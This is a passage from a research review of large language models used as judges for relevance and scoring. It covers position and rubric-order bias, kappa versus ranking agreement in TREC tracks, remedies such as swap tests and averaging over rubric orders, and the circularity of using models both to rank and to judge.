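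In another test, the models checked 600 answers to very hard exam questions against the correct answers. They were right 96.5% of the time on average. The level of detail in the prompt changed their accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points, but it changed the kind of errors they made. With the shortest prompt, 81.3% of the errors were wrong answers that the judge accepted, compared with 52.4% with the longest. At the average accuracy, a judge makes 21 errors in 600, so it would wrongly accept about 17 answers with the shortest prompt and 11 with the longest. A similar shift in a relevance judge would change how many passages it counts as relevant but hardly affect its accuracy.

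The accuracy figures probably overstate the judges' accuracy, because Vaugrante and Hagendorff counted a verdict as correct whenever at least 90% of their judge designs agreed on it. They decided the correct verdict by hand only for the remaining 47 answers. On those 47 answers, switching the model changed 36.5% of the verdicts and switching the prompt changed 17.5%. Relevance and essay quality involve many borderline cases, so the small average effects on clear-cut answers may not hold there.

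### Why merging grades raises kappa

Binary labels usually agree better with human labels than grades do, even if the judge reads no better. Suppose an assessor and a judge grade the same 100 passages from 0 to 3:

| Assessor's grade | Judge: 0 | Judge: 1 | Judge: 2 | Judge: 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (40 passages) | 25 | 12 | 3 | 0 |
| 1 (20 passages) | 4 | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| 2 (20 passages) | 1 | 4 | 8 | 7 |
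| 3 (20 passages) | 0 | 1 | 6 | 13 |

They agree on 54 of the 100 passages, and kappa is 0.38. If grades 0 and 1 are counted as irrelevant and grades 2 and 3 as relevant, agreement rises to 83 passages, because 29 of the 46 disagreements were between 0 and 1 or between 2 and 3. Agreement expected by chance also rises, from 0.26 to 0.51, but kappa still increases to 0.65. Kappa would be 0.57 if the split were between 0 and the other grades, and 0.54 if it were between 3 and the rest.

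Dewan, Liu and Shah (2025) report the same pattern for a real judge in *TRUE*. On the 2019 Deep Learning track, its kappa was 0.25 with four grades and 0.46 when the grades were merged into two with the usual split between 1 and 2. Kappa was 0.38 with the split between 0 and 1, and 0.27 with the split between 2 and 3. Asking the judge for only two labels has a similar effect. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) by Yu, Li and colleagues, all four small models had higher kappas with binary prompts than with graded ones. A binary kappa of 0.45 is therefore not evidence that a judge is better than one with a four-grade kappa of 0.35.

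Merging also discards the difference between a good passage and the best one. In *Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods* (2025), Arabzadeh and Clarke had GPT-4o judge passages in several ways and compared the resulting order with the assessors'. In pairs where the assessors had given one passage the highest grade for the query and the other a lower grade above 0, the binary judge gave both passages the same label 77% of the time. A pairwise judge, which saw each pair in both orders, picked the higher-graded passage in 71% of these pairs.

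Binary labels worked well for ranking search systems, though. The table gives Kendall's tau with the official human ranking. Arabzadeh and Clarke scored each system by how closely its results matched the best order implied by the labels, a measure that works for all three kinds of judging.

| GPT-4o's task | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary labels | 0.869 | 0.922 | 0.904 |
| Grades from 0 to 3 (UMBRELA) | 0.920 | 0.894 | 0.890 |
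| Pairwise choices | 0.911 | 0.852 | 0.816 |

Pairwise judging was best at ordering passages but worst at ranking systems in two of the three years. So the right scale depends on what the labels are for. A search team comparing many systems may need only two labels, but a team looking for the single best passage per query needs finer ones.

### Longer scales and favoured numbers

Results for longer scales conflict. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), twelve graduate students and six models scored the same 150 items on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. The average human score and the average model score agreed most on the 0 to 5 scale and least on the 0 to 10 scale. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's experiment, scales of 0 to 1 (with decimals) and 0 to 100 gave a mean error of 0.44 points per sentence, compared with 0.55 for the two seven-point scales.

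Differences in design could explain this. Li, Zhao and colleagues allowed fractions on every scale, so they tested the size of the numbers rather than how finely a judge could grade. Their human raters also scored everything again on each scale, so the human and model scores both changed. Vaugrante and Hagendorff kept the human ratings fixed, but one of their seven-point scales ran from −3 to 3 and caused most of the problems. On that scale, the models overrated toxicity by 0.31 points on average, perhaps because they took 0 to mean "neutral" rather than the midpoint between harmless and extremely toxic. In one case, changing the scale alone moved a judge's average toxicity score by 0.93 points.

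Neither study included relevance grades or essays. Using the human graders' scale is a sensible default because it avoids converting scores. Li, Zhao and colleagues also found that a model's scores on different scales matched less well for chatbot answers and summaries than for tasks with clearer criteria, so a simple conversion is riskiest for open-ended writing.

A judge may also use only part of a long scale. On the 1 to 99 scale that Wang, Zhang and Choi tried, GPT-4o's scores tied 20% of the time. If it had used every number equally often, unrelated scores would have tied only about 1% of the time, so it must have used some numbers more often than others. The tie rate doesn't show whether these were round numbers such as 70 and 80. On short scales, judges may favour the middle grades. Dewan and colleagues say that LLM relevance labels bunch in the middle, and blame this for their judge's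 weak results on some ranking measures.

Counting how often a judge returns each label is enough to find tendencies such as rarely using the extreme labels, and comparing these counts with those from human graders shows whether the tendencies matter. Human essay scores also cluster in the middle, so a judge that rarely gives extreme scores can match many of them and still misgrade most of the best and worst essays.

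### Renamed and reordered labels

A rubric can list its bands from 1 to 5 or from 5 to 1, and label them 1 to 5 or E to A, without changing what any band means. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, made such changes and measured how often the scores differed from those given with the bands numbered and listed from 1 to 5. The table shows the percentages for 2,780 model-written responses to a range of tasks.

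| Judge | Listed 5 to 1 | Random order | Letters E to A | Roman numerals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23.6 | 22.6 | 18.2 | 16.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 24.2 | 30.9 | 19.9 | 19.5 |
| Qwen3 32B | 28.6 | 26.1 | 25.1 | 28.9 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 31.0 | 28.0 | 25.4 | 21.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 46.2 | 34.9 | 30.5 | 33.0 |

Most of the changes were small. When the list was reversed, GPT-4o's scores changed by an average of 0.29 points across all responses, or about 1.2 points among the scores that changed. Some scores would probably also have changed if the researchers had rerun the original prompt. Still, a pupil could reasonably object if an essay's score moved from 3 to 4 because the rubric was reversed.

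These counts don't show whether the judge favours a particular place in the list. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, separated position from score by using ten orders of a five-level rubric. Five of the orders each start at a different score and wrap around, as in 2, 3, 4, 5, 1, and the other five are the same sequences reversed. Each score therefore appears twice in every position. If position had no effect, a judge would choose each position 20% of the time across the ten orders, whatever the quality of the texts.

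On 1,600 ratings of news summaries, Gemma 3 27B chose the last position 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS 20B favored the first position, choosing it 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%. The larger GPT-OSS 120B stayed within about one percentage point of 20% for both. Position bias was usually weakest on scales with three or five levels and stronger with two or nine. Gemma 3 27B's bias roughly doubled between five levels and nine.

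The order also affected which response scored highest. When Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues averaged scores over the ten orders instead of using only the usual order, the top-scoring response of four changed for 15% to 41% of the prompts. Some of these changes may only reflect ties. A single order gives mostly whole-number scores, so several responses can share first place, and averaging then separates them.

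#### Criteria, examples and batches

When a model gives several scores in one reply, the order of the criteria can also affect the scores. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues moved each criterion, such as fluency or coherence, to different places in the list. Position had a statistically significant effect in 58 of 60 tests. The largest difference in a criterion's average score between positions was 0.80 points on a five-point scale. An analytic essay rubric that always lists organisation first and grammar last could have the same problem.

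The order of scored examples can matter too, as with the drift towards the last example in the interview study by Huynh and colleagues.

Grading a batch of essays in one call avoids repeating the rubric, but each essay then follows different texts and, usually, the scores the model has already given them. Shuffling the batch and grading it again would show whether an essay's score depends on the essays around it. The simplest protection is to grade one essay per call, so that no other pupil's work can affect the score.

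### The swap test

The usual check for position bias in pairwise judging is to run each pair twice, swapping the order of the texts. The choice is stable if the judge picks the same text both times, but position decided the outcome if it picks whichever text came first, or whichever came second, in both runs.

The flip rate is the share of pairs whose outcome changes when the two texts swap places. It doesn't show whether the judge favours one position. Suppose the outcome changes in 30 of 100 pairs. If the judge picked whichever text came first both times in 15 of these pairs, and whichever came second in the other 15, it has no overall preference for either position, though it is unreliable on close calls. If the split is 28 to 2, it strongly favours the text that comes first, and whoever decides the order also influences the result.

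Zheng and colleagues described position bias in 2023. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) report that earlier studies found flip rates of 25% to 50%. They then tested 17 judges, with reasoning switched off or limited where possible, on pairs of chatbot answers from MT-Bench and on pairs from JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct. The last column of the table shows the agreement between repeated runs of the same MT-Bench comparisons, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement.

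| Judge | Flip rate, MT-Bench | Flip rate, JudgeBench | Agreement between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.5% | 2.0% | 0.977 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 0.958 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.7% | 25.3% | 0.954 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8.8% | 18.8% | 0.916 |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.4% | 10.5% | 0.932 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 12.7% | 38.0% | 0.959 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 18.1% | 15.6% | 0.888 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 18.9% | 36.7% | 0.992 |

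The best of these models are much more stable than the earlier judges, but newer models are not always more stable. GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, flipped more often on MT-Bench than Llama 3.3 70B, released in 2024.

Norman and colleagues also measure position bias by how far the first text's share of wins is from one half. Some of these values don't fit the flip rates. Without ties, the bias can be at most half the flip rate, which happens when every flip favours the first text. For Qwen 3 8B on MT-Bench, that limit is 0.095, but the reported value is 0.192. Ties may explain the gap, because they lower the first text's share of wins even when the judge has no positional preference. The flip rates are therefore easier to interpret.

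Other recent tests still find high rates. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports changed outcomes in 76.2% of pairs for Llama 3 8B, 44.4% for Qwen3 4B and 25.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), eight judges compared chatbot responses containing advertisements. Their average rate was 31.4%, and the lowest was 24.4%.

#### Swapping search passages

Yu and colleagues ran the swap test on relevance, using passages from the 2019 and 2020 Deep Learning tracks. For each query, they sampled up to 60 pairs in which the assessors had rated one passage higher than the other. Four small open models had to choose one passage from each pair, with no ties allowed.

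| Judge | Choice changed, 2019 | Choice changed, 2020 | Correct when unchanged, 2019 | Correct when unchanged, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 43.7% | 39.9% | 89.5% | 89.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 32.0% | 23.8% | 84.7% | 85.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 35.6% | 30.4% | 87.8% | 88.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 45.4% | 41.5% | 92.7% | 93.1% |

Reversing the order of the passages changed the choice in about 24% to 45% of pairs. The lowest figure, 23.8% for Llama in 2020, is probably a misprint, because the shares of correct, changed and wrong outcomes in that row add up to 94%, while those in every other row add up to 100%. A rate of 29.8% would bring the total to 100% and make the range 30% to 45%.

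Qwen changed its choice most often when the passages were swapped, but it was also right most often when its choice stayed the same. A judge can therefore have a high flip rate because it gives a stable answer only when the difference is clear. Even so, the models changed their choice on nearly a third of the easiest pairs, where one passage had the top grade for the query and the other was irrelevant. Label probabilities were of little use for detecting these changes, since in about three quarters of all pairs where the choice changed, the model gave its choice a probability above 0.95 in both orders.

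#### When position matters most

*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, notes that position bias is strongest when the two texts are close in quality. The direction of the bias varies between models. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which used news summaries, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose whichever summary came second in both orders 794 times, and whichever came first only once. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the counts were 68 and 38. A correction made for one judge could therefore make another worse.

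A model can also do well on one kind of text and badly on another. Claude Opus 4.6 was among the most stable judges of chatbot answers, but it had one of the most visible position effects in *Tampered ML* (2026), where models chose between an original research design and a version with a planted flaw. When Opus 4.6 picked the original in only one of the two orders, its explanation for that correct choice identified the flaw 92% of the time. Luck alone would not produce such explanations, so the model was evidently able to find the flaw, but whether it did depended on the order.

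### Differences between identical runs

A model can give different labels when it is run more than once on the same prompt. How often this happens depends largely on the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each token. At temperature 0, the model should always pick the most probable token. Norman and colleagues cite earlier studies in which judges repeated their verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature 0, but as little as 70% at temperature 1.

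Their own tests at temperature 0 still found some variation. On MT-Bench, single runs matched a judge's majority verdict between 94.3% and 99.5% of the time, depending on the model. They also warn that providers can change a hosted model without notice, so a prompt that gives stable labels now may give different ones in a few months. Regrading a fixed set of texts periodically would reveal such a change.

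Repeatability is a poor guide to position bias. Qwen 3 8B had the most repeatable verdicts of the 17 judges and the highest flip rate on MT-Bench. A judge that always picked the first text would score a perfect 1 for agreement between runs. Random variation can also be mistaken for position bias, because a judge that varies at random will change some of its choices in a swap test even if it ignores position. Running a sample of pairs twice in the same order gives an estimate of how many choices change without a swap.

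### Remedies and their cost

Judging every pair in both orders doubles the number of calls, but it lets the user keep the consistent verdicts and treat the rest as ties. In the experiment by Yu and colleagues, the consistent verdicts were right 85% to 93% of the time, but most models gave inconsistent verdicts on a third or more of the pairs. The user can send those pairs to a human or a stronger judge, or accept the ties.

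Choosing at random which text comes first requires no extra model calls. Over many pairs, it stops a preference for one position from systematically helping one system, though individual verdicts can still be wrong. It also keeps a judge from scoring well on a benchmark by always choosing the same position. The standard loader for RewardBench put the better response first every time, so a judge that always answered "first" would have scored 100%. Norman and colleagues had to randomise the order before they could compute a meaningful kappa.

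For pointwise grading with a rubric, the equivalent is to average scores over several orders of the rubric's levels. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues measured how much each option improved correlation with human scores, as a percentage of the improvement from using ten different orders.

| What the user runs | Calls per text | Share of the improvement |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed order | 1 | 0% |
| The same order ten times | 10 | 8% |
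| Three different orders | 3 | 70% |
| Five different orders | 5 | 87% |
| Ten different orders | 10 | 100% |

Repeating the same prompt at temperature 0 helps little because it mostly returns the same score with the same bias. Randomly chosen rubric orders worked about as well as balanced ones. But averaging over orders clearly beat repeating the usual one in only 8 of 12 combinations of model and data, and the gains were largest for strongly biased judges. Before paying for three calls per essay, a user can grade a hundred essays with the rubric in its usual order and in reverse, and check whether reversing it changes the scores more than rerunning the same prompt does.

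Changing the prompt takes less compute but is less effective. Telling the judge to ignore the order of the levels reduced the position effect by only about 1%. Adding two worked examples as reference points, one for each end of the scale, reduced it by about a third. Writing the rubric as continuous prose instead of a list increased the effect by about a fifth.

Averaging over different models reduces other errors besides order effects. When Vaugrante and Hagendorff combined three models, the average deviation from human ratings fell by 37% for sentiment and 35% for toxicity. They suggest combining two or three models and prompt designs. Three prompts on each of three models would take nine calls per text, so it makes sense to start with the choice that changes the labels most in a small trial.

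A statistical model can replace some of the extra calls when the goal is to rank systems. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (Katoch, Selby and colleagues, 2026) proposes a model that jointly estimates the systems' quality, each judge's severity, position bias and a preference for long answers. The paper reports that the model ranks systems reliably from far fewer comparisons and needs negligible computation compared with a round of judging. Such a model can correct a ranking for a judge's average preference for the second text, but it can't identify which individual verdicts that preference determined.

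## Agreement with human assessors on relevance

An LLM judge and a human assessor can disagree about a large share of the passages and still rank search systems in nearly the same order. Much of the argument over LLM relevance labels is about how far to trust the agreement on rankings, given the disagreement on passages.

### Single passages

The best-documented judge is UMBRELA with GPT-4o. Upadhyay and colleagues ran it on passages that TREC assessors had already graded for the five Deep Learning tracks, and Meng and colleagues later used the same labels with two more ranking measures. The table shows agreement on passages first, then Kendall's tau for the ranking of systems entered in each track. MRR@10 is the average over queries of a score that depends only on the first relevant result in the top ten. The score is 1 if that result is at rank 1, 1/2 if it is at rank 2, and so on.

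| Track | Kappa, two labels | Kappa, four grades | Tau, nDCG@10 | Tau, MAP@100 | Tau, MRR@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| 2020 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| 2021 | 0.49 | 0.37 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| 2022 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| 2023 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

With two labels, kappa lies between 0.42 and 0.50. UMBRELA returned the assessor's exact grade for roughly 75% of the passages graded 0, 50% of those graded 1, 30% of those graded 2 and 45% of those graded 3. Agreement was therefore lowest at grade 2, just above the cutoff between irrelevant and relevant passages.

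Some of the disagreements may be the assessors' fault. Upadhyay and colleagues looked at passages in the 2019 data that people had graded 3 and the model had graded 0. For the query "what is the daily life of thai people", one passage explains the colours of the Thai flag. For a query about Medicare's definition of mechanical ventilation, another describes a mask worn during sleep. Neither passage seems to deserve a 3, but two hand-picked cases don't show how often the assessors were wrong.

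Human assessors also disagree with each other. Faggioli and colleagues cite a kappa of 0.52 from an older experiment that compared two kinds of human judgment. Their own judge, GPT-3.5, reached only 0.26 in 2023, so UMBRELA closed most of the gap between 0.26 and 0.52. The comparison is rough because the two kappas come from different collections.

A fairer test has people and models grade the same texts. *NORMASTCU* (Fernandes, Castro and colleagues, 2026) did this with 812 query-document pairs from Brazil's federal audit court. Four of the court's auditors graded the documents from 0 to 2. DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5-mini and the Brazilian model Sabiazinho-4 did the same, each with two prompts. The figures below are quadratic weighted kappas.

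| Who is compared | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Two auditors | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| A model and an auditor | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Two models, or one model with two prompts | 0.63 | 0.91 |

Every pair of auditors agreed with each other more closely than any model agreed with any auditor. Some of the auditors' disagreement came from vague queries, such as "rules of procedure", which could mean the rules of the court or those of its training institute.

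Vague queries can't explain most of the models' disagreement, though. On 437 pairs, the auditors who graded the document all agreed on the grade. DeepSeek matched them on about 75% of these pairs, GPT-5-mini on 57% or 58% depending on the prompt, and Sabiazinho on 65% or 53%. The auditors had an advantage, since they had helped curate the collection and knew its contents.

### Newer models and harder queries

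TREC added a relevance-judgment task in 2025, in which teams submitted labels instead of search results. The scores were low. In their overview of the track, Upadhyay and colleagues report a best kappa of 0.21, for gpt-oss-120b at a medium reasoning setting. The same model and prompt got 0.12 at the high setting, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 0.15, and GPT-5 got 0.10.

These models are newer than the GPT-4o behind UMBRELA, so the task probably explains the lower agreement. On the 2025 scale, the grade depends on how many parts of a long request the passage covers, so any miscount could change the grade. The prompt's extra deduction for irrelevant text would also have lowered agreement for entries that used the prompt.

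The overview also gives an "agreement fraction", with a maximum of 0.34. This is more likely to count pairs of passages that the entry and the assessor put in the same order than to count identical labels. Some entries have an agreement fraction but no kappa, apparently because they did not use the 0 to 4 scale, and labels on different scales can't be identical. If it does count pairs, ties lower it, and a judge that never reversed a pair could still get a poor score.

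Judges also err in different directions. *LLMs as Assessors* (Saha, Mitra and Dutta, 2026) tested three models on whole Wikipedia articles from a search collection built in 2009. The irrelevant articles in the table all came from the top 100 of a merged ranking of the search systems, so they were the kind of article that such systems return.

| Judge | Relevant articles it accepted | Irrelevant articles it accepted |
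|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90% | 70% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 61% | 22% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 57% | 19% |

Llama labelled nearly every article relevant, while the two GPT models missed about four in ten relevant articles. The GPT models are exceptions, since most LLM judges overrate relevance.

The assessors for this collection had also highlighted the relevant text in each article, so Saha and colleagues could test whether the models would pick out the same parts. With its most precise set of examples, GPT-4.1-mini found 72% of the highlighted text, and the assessors had highlighted 62% of what it marked. It did worse when the useful text was scattered over several places. A one-word label doesn't show which parts of an article a model would mark as relevant. The highlighting and the labelling were separate calls, so the test doesn't show that the model's labels rested on the wrong text.

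### Rankings of whole systems

The tau values in the first table are much higher than the kappas beside them, and kappa predicts them poorly. The 2019 track has the best two-label kappa but only the fourth-best tau on nDCG@10. On the 2021 track, GPT-3.5 had a kappa of 0.26 and a tau of 0.86 on nDCG@10, while UMBRELA had 0.49 and 0.93. Nearly doubling kappa removed about half of the swapped pairs, which were already few.

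How well a model's labels reproduce the ranking of systems also depends on the measure. UMBRELA's labels reproduced the ranking by MAP@100 better than the ranking by MRR@10 in all five years, though in 2023 the difference was tiny. One wrong label at the top of a list can change the reciprocal rank from 1 to 1/2, whereas MAP@100 spreads the effect of an error over many results. On the Brazilian documents, by contrast, MRR was one of the more reliable measures, with a tau of 0.83 to 0.94, compared with 0.81 to 0.92 for nDCG@10 and 0.79 to 0.87 for precision at 10. But Fernandes and colleagues had only 15 systems, and eight were variants of BM25, a keyword method that scores documents by the query words they contain, so their results alone are not enough to justify choosing a measure.

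The same study compared each auditor's ranking with the ranking from the averaged human grades. On nDCG@10, two of the auditors had a tau of 0.54, well below every model, but those two had skipped 99 and 87 of the pairs, while the others had each skipped seven. Missing labels normally count as irrelevant, so the skipped pairs probably explain much of their low tau.

#### TREC 2024

The strongest claim for automatic labels came from the 2024 track on retrieval-augmented generation. *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* covers 77 runs from 19 teams. The organisers took fresh queries from Bing's logs shortly before the deadline, so no model could have seen human labels for them in training. NIST's assessors graded 27 topics in the usual way, and UMBRELA graded the same passages. The overall tau between the run rankings from the two sets of labels was 0.89.

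The organisers also tried two mixed procedures on other topics. In one, UMBRELA removed the passages it graded 0, and the assessors graded the rest without seeing its labels. In the other, the assessors saw the labels and corrected them. Both cut the number of passages to read by about 40%, but neither seemed to improve agreement with fully manual rankings. The organisers concluded that automatic labels can replace manual ones for scoring runs, and that adding human assessment to the automatic process brings no obvious benefit.

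That second conclusion is shaky because each procedure had its own set of about 30 topics. No topic had both mixed and fully manual labels, so they couldn't be compared directly. Showing assessors the model's answer also risks biasing them. Fernandes and colleagues cite an earlier Brazilian collection in which an expert who reviewed a model's relevance scores agreed with them throughout, and the collection's creators suspected confirmation bias.

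#### TREC 2025

For 2025, the organisers replaced the single model with an ensemble of GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Qwen3 model and two sizes of GPT-OSS. The assessors graded passages for 22 narratives, and 46 runs have both manual and automatic scores. In the published nDCG@30 scores, the manual and automatic rankings order 41 of the 1,035 pairs of runs differently, which gives a tau of about 0.92. The same two runs come first and second in both rankings. An ensemble that the organisers entered in the relevance-judgment task, probably the same one, had a kappa of only 0.18.

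Agreement was weaker on single narratives. Upadhyay and colleagues calculated tau in three ways: on each run's average score, within each narrative and then averaged, and over all combinations of narrative and run. The first gave a close match. The other two showed much more scatter, though less when the measure covered more of the results, as nDCG@100 does. The automatic labels can therefore be used to tell which system is better overall, but they are much less reliable for telling which one did better on a particular query.

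### Why poor labels can still rank systems correctly

The judge from the 100-passage example accepted 85% of the relevant passages and 22.5% of the irrelevant ones. Now let it grade the results of two search systems. In truth, 60% of system A's results are relevant and 40% of system B's are. The judge accepts

- for A, 0.60 × 0.85 + 0.40 × 0.225 = 0.60
- for B, 0.40 × 0.85 + 0.60 × 0.225 = 0.475

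so A appears to have 60% relevant results and B 47.5%. A is still ahead, but its lead has shrunk from 20 points to 12.5. A's figure is right only by luck, because the relevant results that the judge missed happen to balance the irrelevant ones it accepted.

In general, if $p$ is the true share of relevant results, $t$ the share of relevant passages that the judge accepts and $f$ the share of irrelevant passages that it accepts, the apparent share is

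$$q = f + (t - f)\,p$$

The apparent share rises with the true share whenever $t$ is larger than $f$, so a judge needs only to accept relevant passages more often than irrelevant ones. The difference between two systems shrinks by the factor $t - f$. With the acceptance rates that Saha and colleagues measured, the same two systems would look like this:

| Judge | System A (60% relevant) | System B (40% relevant) | Apparent lead |
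|---|---|---|---|
| Judge in the example | 60.0% | 47.5% | 12.5 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82.2% | 78.1% | 4.1 points |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 45.6% | 37.9% | 7.7 points |
| GPT-4o-mini | 41.9% | 34.4% | 7.5 points |

All four judges rank A first, but their scores for A range from about 42% to 82%, so comparing scores from different judges tells us little. Rahmani, Siro and colleagues (2025), in *Judging the Judges*, found the same pattern in 42 sets of LLM labels for the 2023 Deep Learning track. Many of the sets ranked the systems consistently but differed in how high they scored them.

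A smaller difference between two runs is harder to distinguish from chance. Faggioli and colleagues tested every pair of runs from 2021 for a statistically significant difference in average precision. They found one in 72% of pairs with human labels and 65% with GPT-3.5 labels. A team relying on GPT-3.5 labels would therefore miss some real improvements.

The example also explains why comparisons on single queries are unreliable. Suppose that for one query A returns six relevant results out of ten and B returns four, with no passages in common. On average the judge accepts 6 of A's results and 4.75 of B's, but with so few passages its errors can easily outweigh a difference of 1.25. If the errors are independent, B comes out ahead on about one query in six, and the two tie slightly more often. Over 50 such queries, B's average would almost never exceed A's.

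#### When the errors favour one system

All of this assumes that the judge makes the same kinds of errors on both systems' results. Suppose instead that it accepts half of B's irrelevant passages, while its other rates stay the same. B's apparent share is then 0.40 × 0.85 + 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.64, which puts B ahead of A. Adding more queries would only make this wrong ranking look more certain, because the error no longer averages out.

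For two systems this far apart, the order changes only if the judge's acceptance rate for B's irrelevant passages rises from 22.5% to over 43%. If the systems are closer, with 56% of B's results truly relevant, a rise to just over 28% is enough. A judge can therefore rank systems of widely varying quality well and still misorder closely matched top systems, which are usually the ones researchers want to compare.

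A judge might grade one system's mistakes more leniently than another's, most obviously when that system picks its results with a model similar to the judge.

### The circularity objection

Faggioli and colleagues raised this problem in 2023, before most of the evidence existed. If a model can label passages for relevance, it can also rank them. A system that uses the same model for ranking would get an inflated score, possibly a perfect one, and systems that work differently, such as those based on matching words, might be at a disadvantage. Ian Soboroff of NIST later said that "retrieval and evaluation are the same problem," a line that Clarke and Dietz quote.

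In the 100-passage example, the judge accepted 35 passages, 17 of which the human had labelled relevant. If a system asks this judge for its labels and returns only those 35, its precision is 100% by the judge's labels and 49% by the human's. This is better than returning all 100 passages, of which only 20% were relevant, but the judge's score no longer measures how good the results are.

Faggioli and colleagues considered two possible answers to this problem and found neither convincing. The first is that the judge might be too expensive to use for ranking, but even an expensive model can re-rank a handful of results. The second is that the judge might have information that the systems lack, but a search system could also be given any information that a program can collect. If people supply the information instead, they are still doing part of the work. Cost has also become less of a barrier.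 At a tenth of a cent per label, re-ranking 20 results costs two cents a query, which is negligible for a TREC entry, though still a lot for a web search engine.

The TREC 2024 study was partly a response to these worries. It noted that Soboroff, who is also one of its authors, opposed fully automatic labels, and it proposed to settle the question with data. A month later, Clarke and Dietz (2024), who had both worked on the 2023 paper, replied in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, using data from the same track.

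#### The top of the 2024 ranking

Their first point is that easy comparisons raised the tau of 0.89, because some of the 2024 runs were so weak that any judge could tell them from the rest. Among the 20 best runs by human labels, tau fell to 0.51, which means that UMBRELA's labels and the human labels ordered about a quarter of the pairs differently. The run ranked first by UMBRELA's labels came fifth by the human labels, and the run ranked first by the human labels came sixth by UMBRELA's.

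Automatic labels reordered the top 20 runs, which is a good reason not to claim a new record based on them. It is weaker evidence that the LLM judge is worse than a human assessor. The best runs scored close together, there were only 27 topics, and a second team of assessors might also have reordered the top 20, though nobody reported that comparison. Clarke and Dietz acknowledge that noise could explain some of the differences.

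The published scores for 2025 show a milder version of the same pattern. The labels identified the leading group of runs but ordered it poorly. The manual and automatic rankings have the same top 20 runs, with a tau of about 0.81 among them, and the same top ten, where tau drops to 0.51.

#### A run built to fool the judge

Clarke's team also entered a run designed to exploit automatic grading. They pooled the top 20 results from 15 preliminary runs, then used GPT-4o to grade them and compare the best ones in pairs. The run ranked fifth with UMBRELA's labels and 28th with human labels. The team graded with the simple prompt from the 2023 paper rather than UMBRELA's, so keeping a judge's prompt secret would do little to prevent this kind of exploitation.

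A second run from the same team, however, used an LLM to re-rank the track's baseline, and it rose from ninth to fourth place with human labels and from seventh to third with UMBRELA's. Re-ranking therefore helped under both sets of labels. Circularity is hard to avoid because a search team could use an LLM in this way to improve its product, with no intention of cheating.

Clarke and Dietz then simulated every system doing this by re-ranking all the 2024 runs with UMBRELA's labels and scoring the results with those same labels. The table shows tau against the human ranking before and after re-ranking.

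| Runs compared | Tau, original runs | Tau, re-ranked runs |
|---|---|---|
| Top 60 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Top 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Top 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |

Among the top five re-ranked runs, tau was −0.40, though this reflects only ten pairs, seven of which were swapped. Part of the fall in the table would occur with any imperfect judge, because sorting every run by the same labels makes the runs more alike and therefore harder to put in order. The gap in scores is a more serious problem. Twelve of the re-ranked runs had an nDCG above 0.95 with UMBRELA's labels, which left almost no room for improvement, but only 0.68 to 0.72 with the human labels.

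Clarke and Dietz also argue on principle that human labels are the standard because they come from people, and that closely imitating those labels shows only that a model is a good ranker. This circularity isn't specific to models, however, since a system that copied one assessor's labels would also get a perfect score from that assessor. The practical difference is that anyone can build GPT-4o into a search engine, which is impossible with a NIST assessor.

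The 2024 evidence supports a narrower claim than the one in the study. Automatic labels reproduced the overall ranking of the runs submitted that year, few of which contained a component similar to the judge. Clarke and Dietz predicted that the match would get worse as more systems adopted such components. The 2025 figures don't show this yet. At least a dozen of the 46 runs, including the top three, used a text-generating model in retrieval, and tau was still about 0.92. But the judge was now an ensemble, and its prompt contained sub-narratives that people had checked and that the search teams did not receive. Extra information of this kind can keep a judge's decisions distinct from a ranker's.

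### Re-rankers as judges

Rankers should also work as judges if judging relevance is really a form of ranking. Meng and colleagues tested this with eight re-rankers from three families. The Rank1 models answer "true" or "false" as monoT5 does, but they write out their reasoning first. The RankLLaMA models only output a score, so the researchers turned it into a label with a cut-off chosen on another year's data. The table shows three of the judges that label with "true" or "false", next to UMBRELA.

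| Judge | Kappa 2019 | Kappa 2021 | Kappa 2023 | Tau 2019 | Tau 2021 | Tau 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UMBRELA | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| monoT5 3B | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Rank1 7B | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Rank1 14B | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

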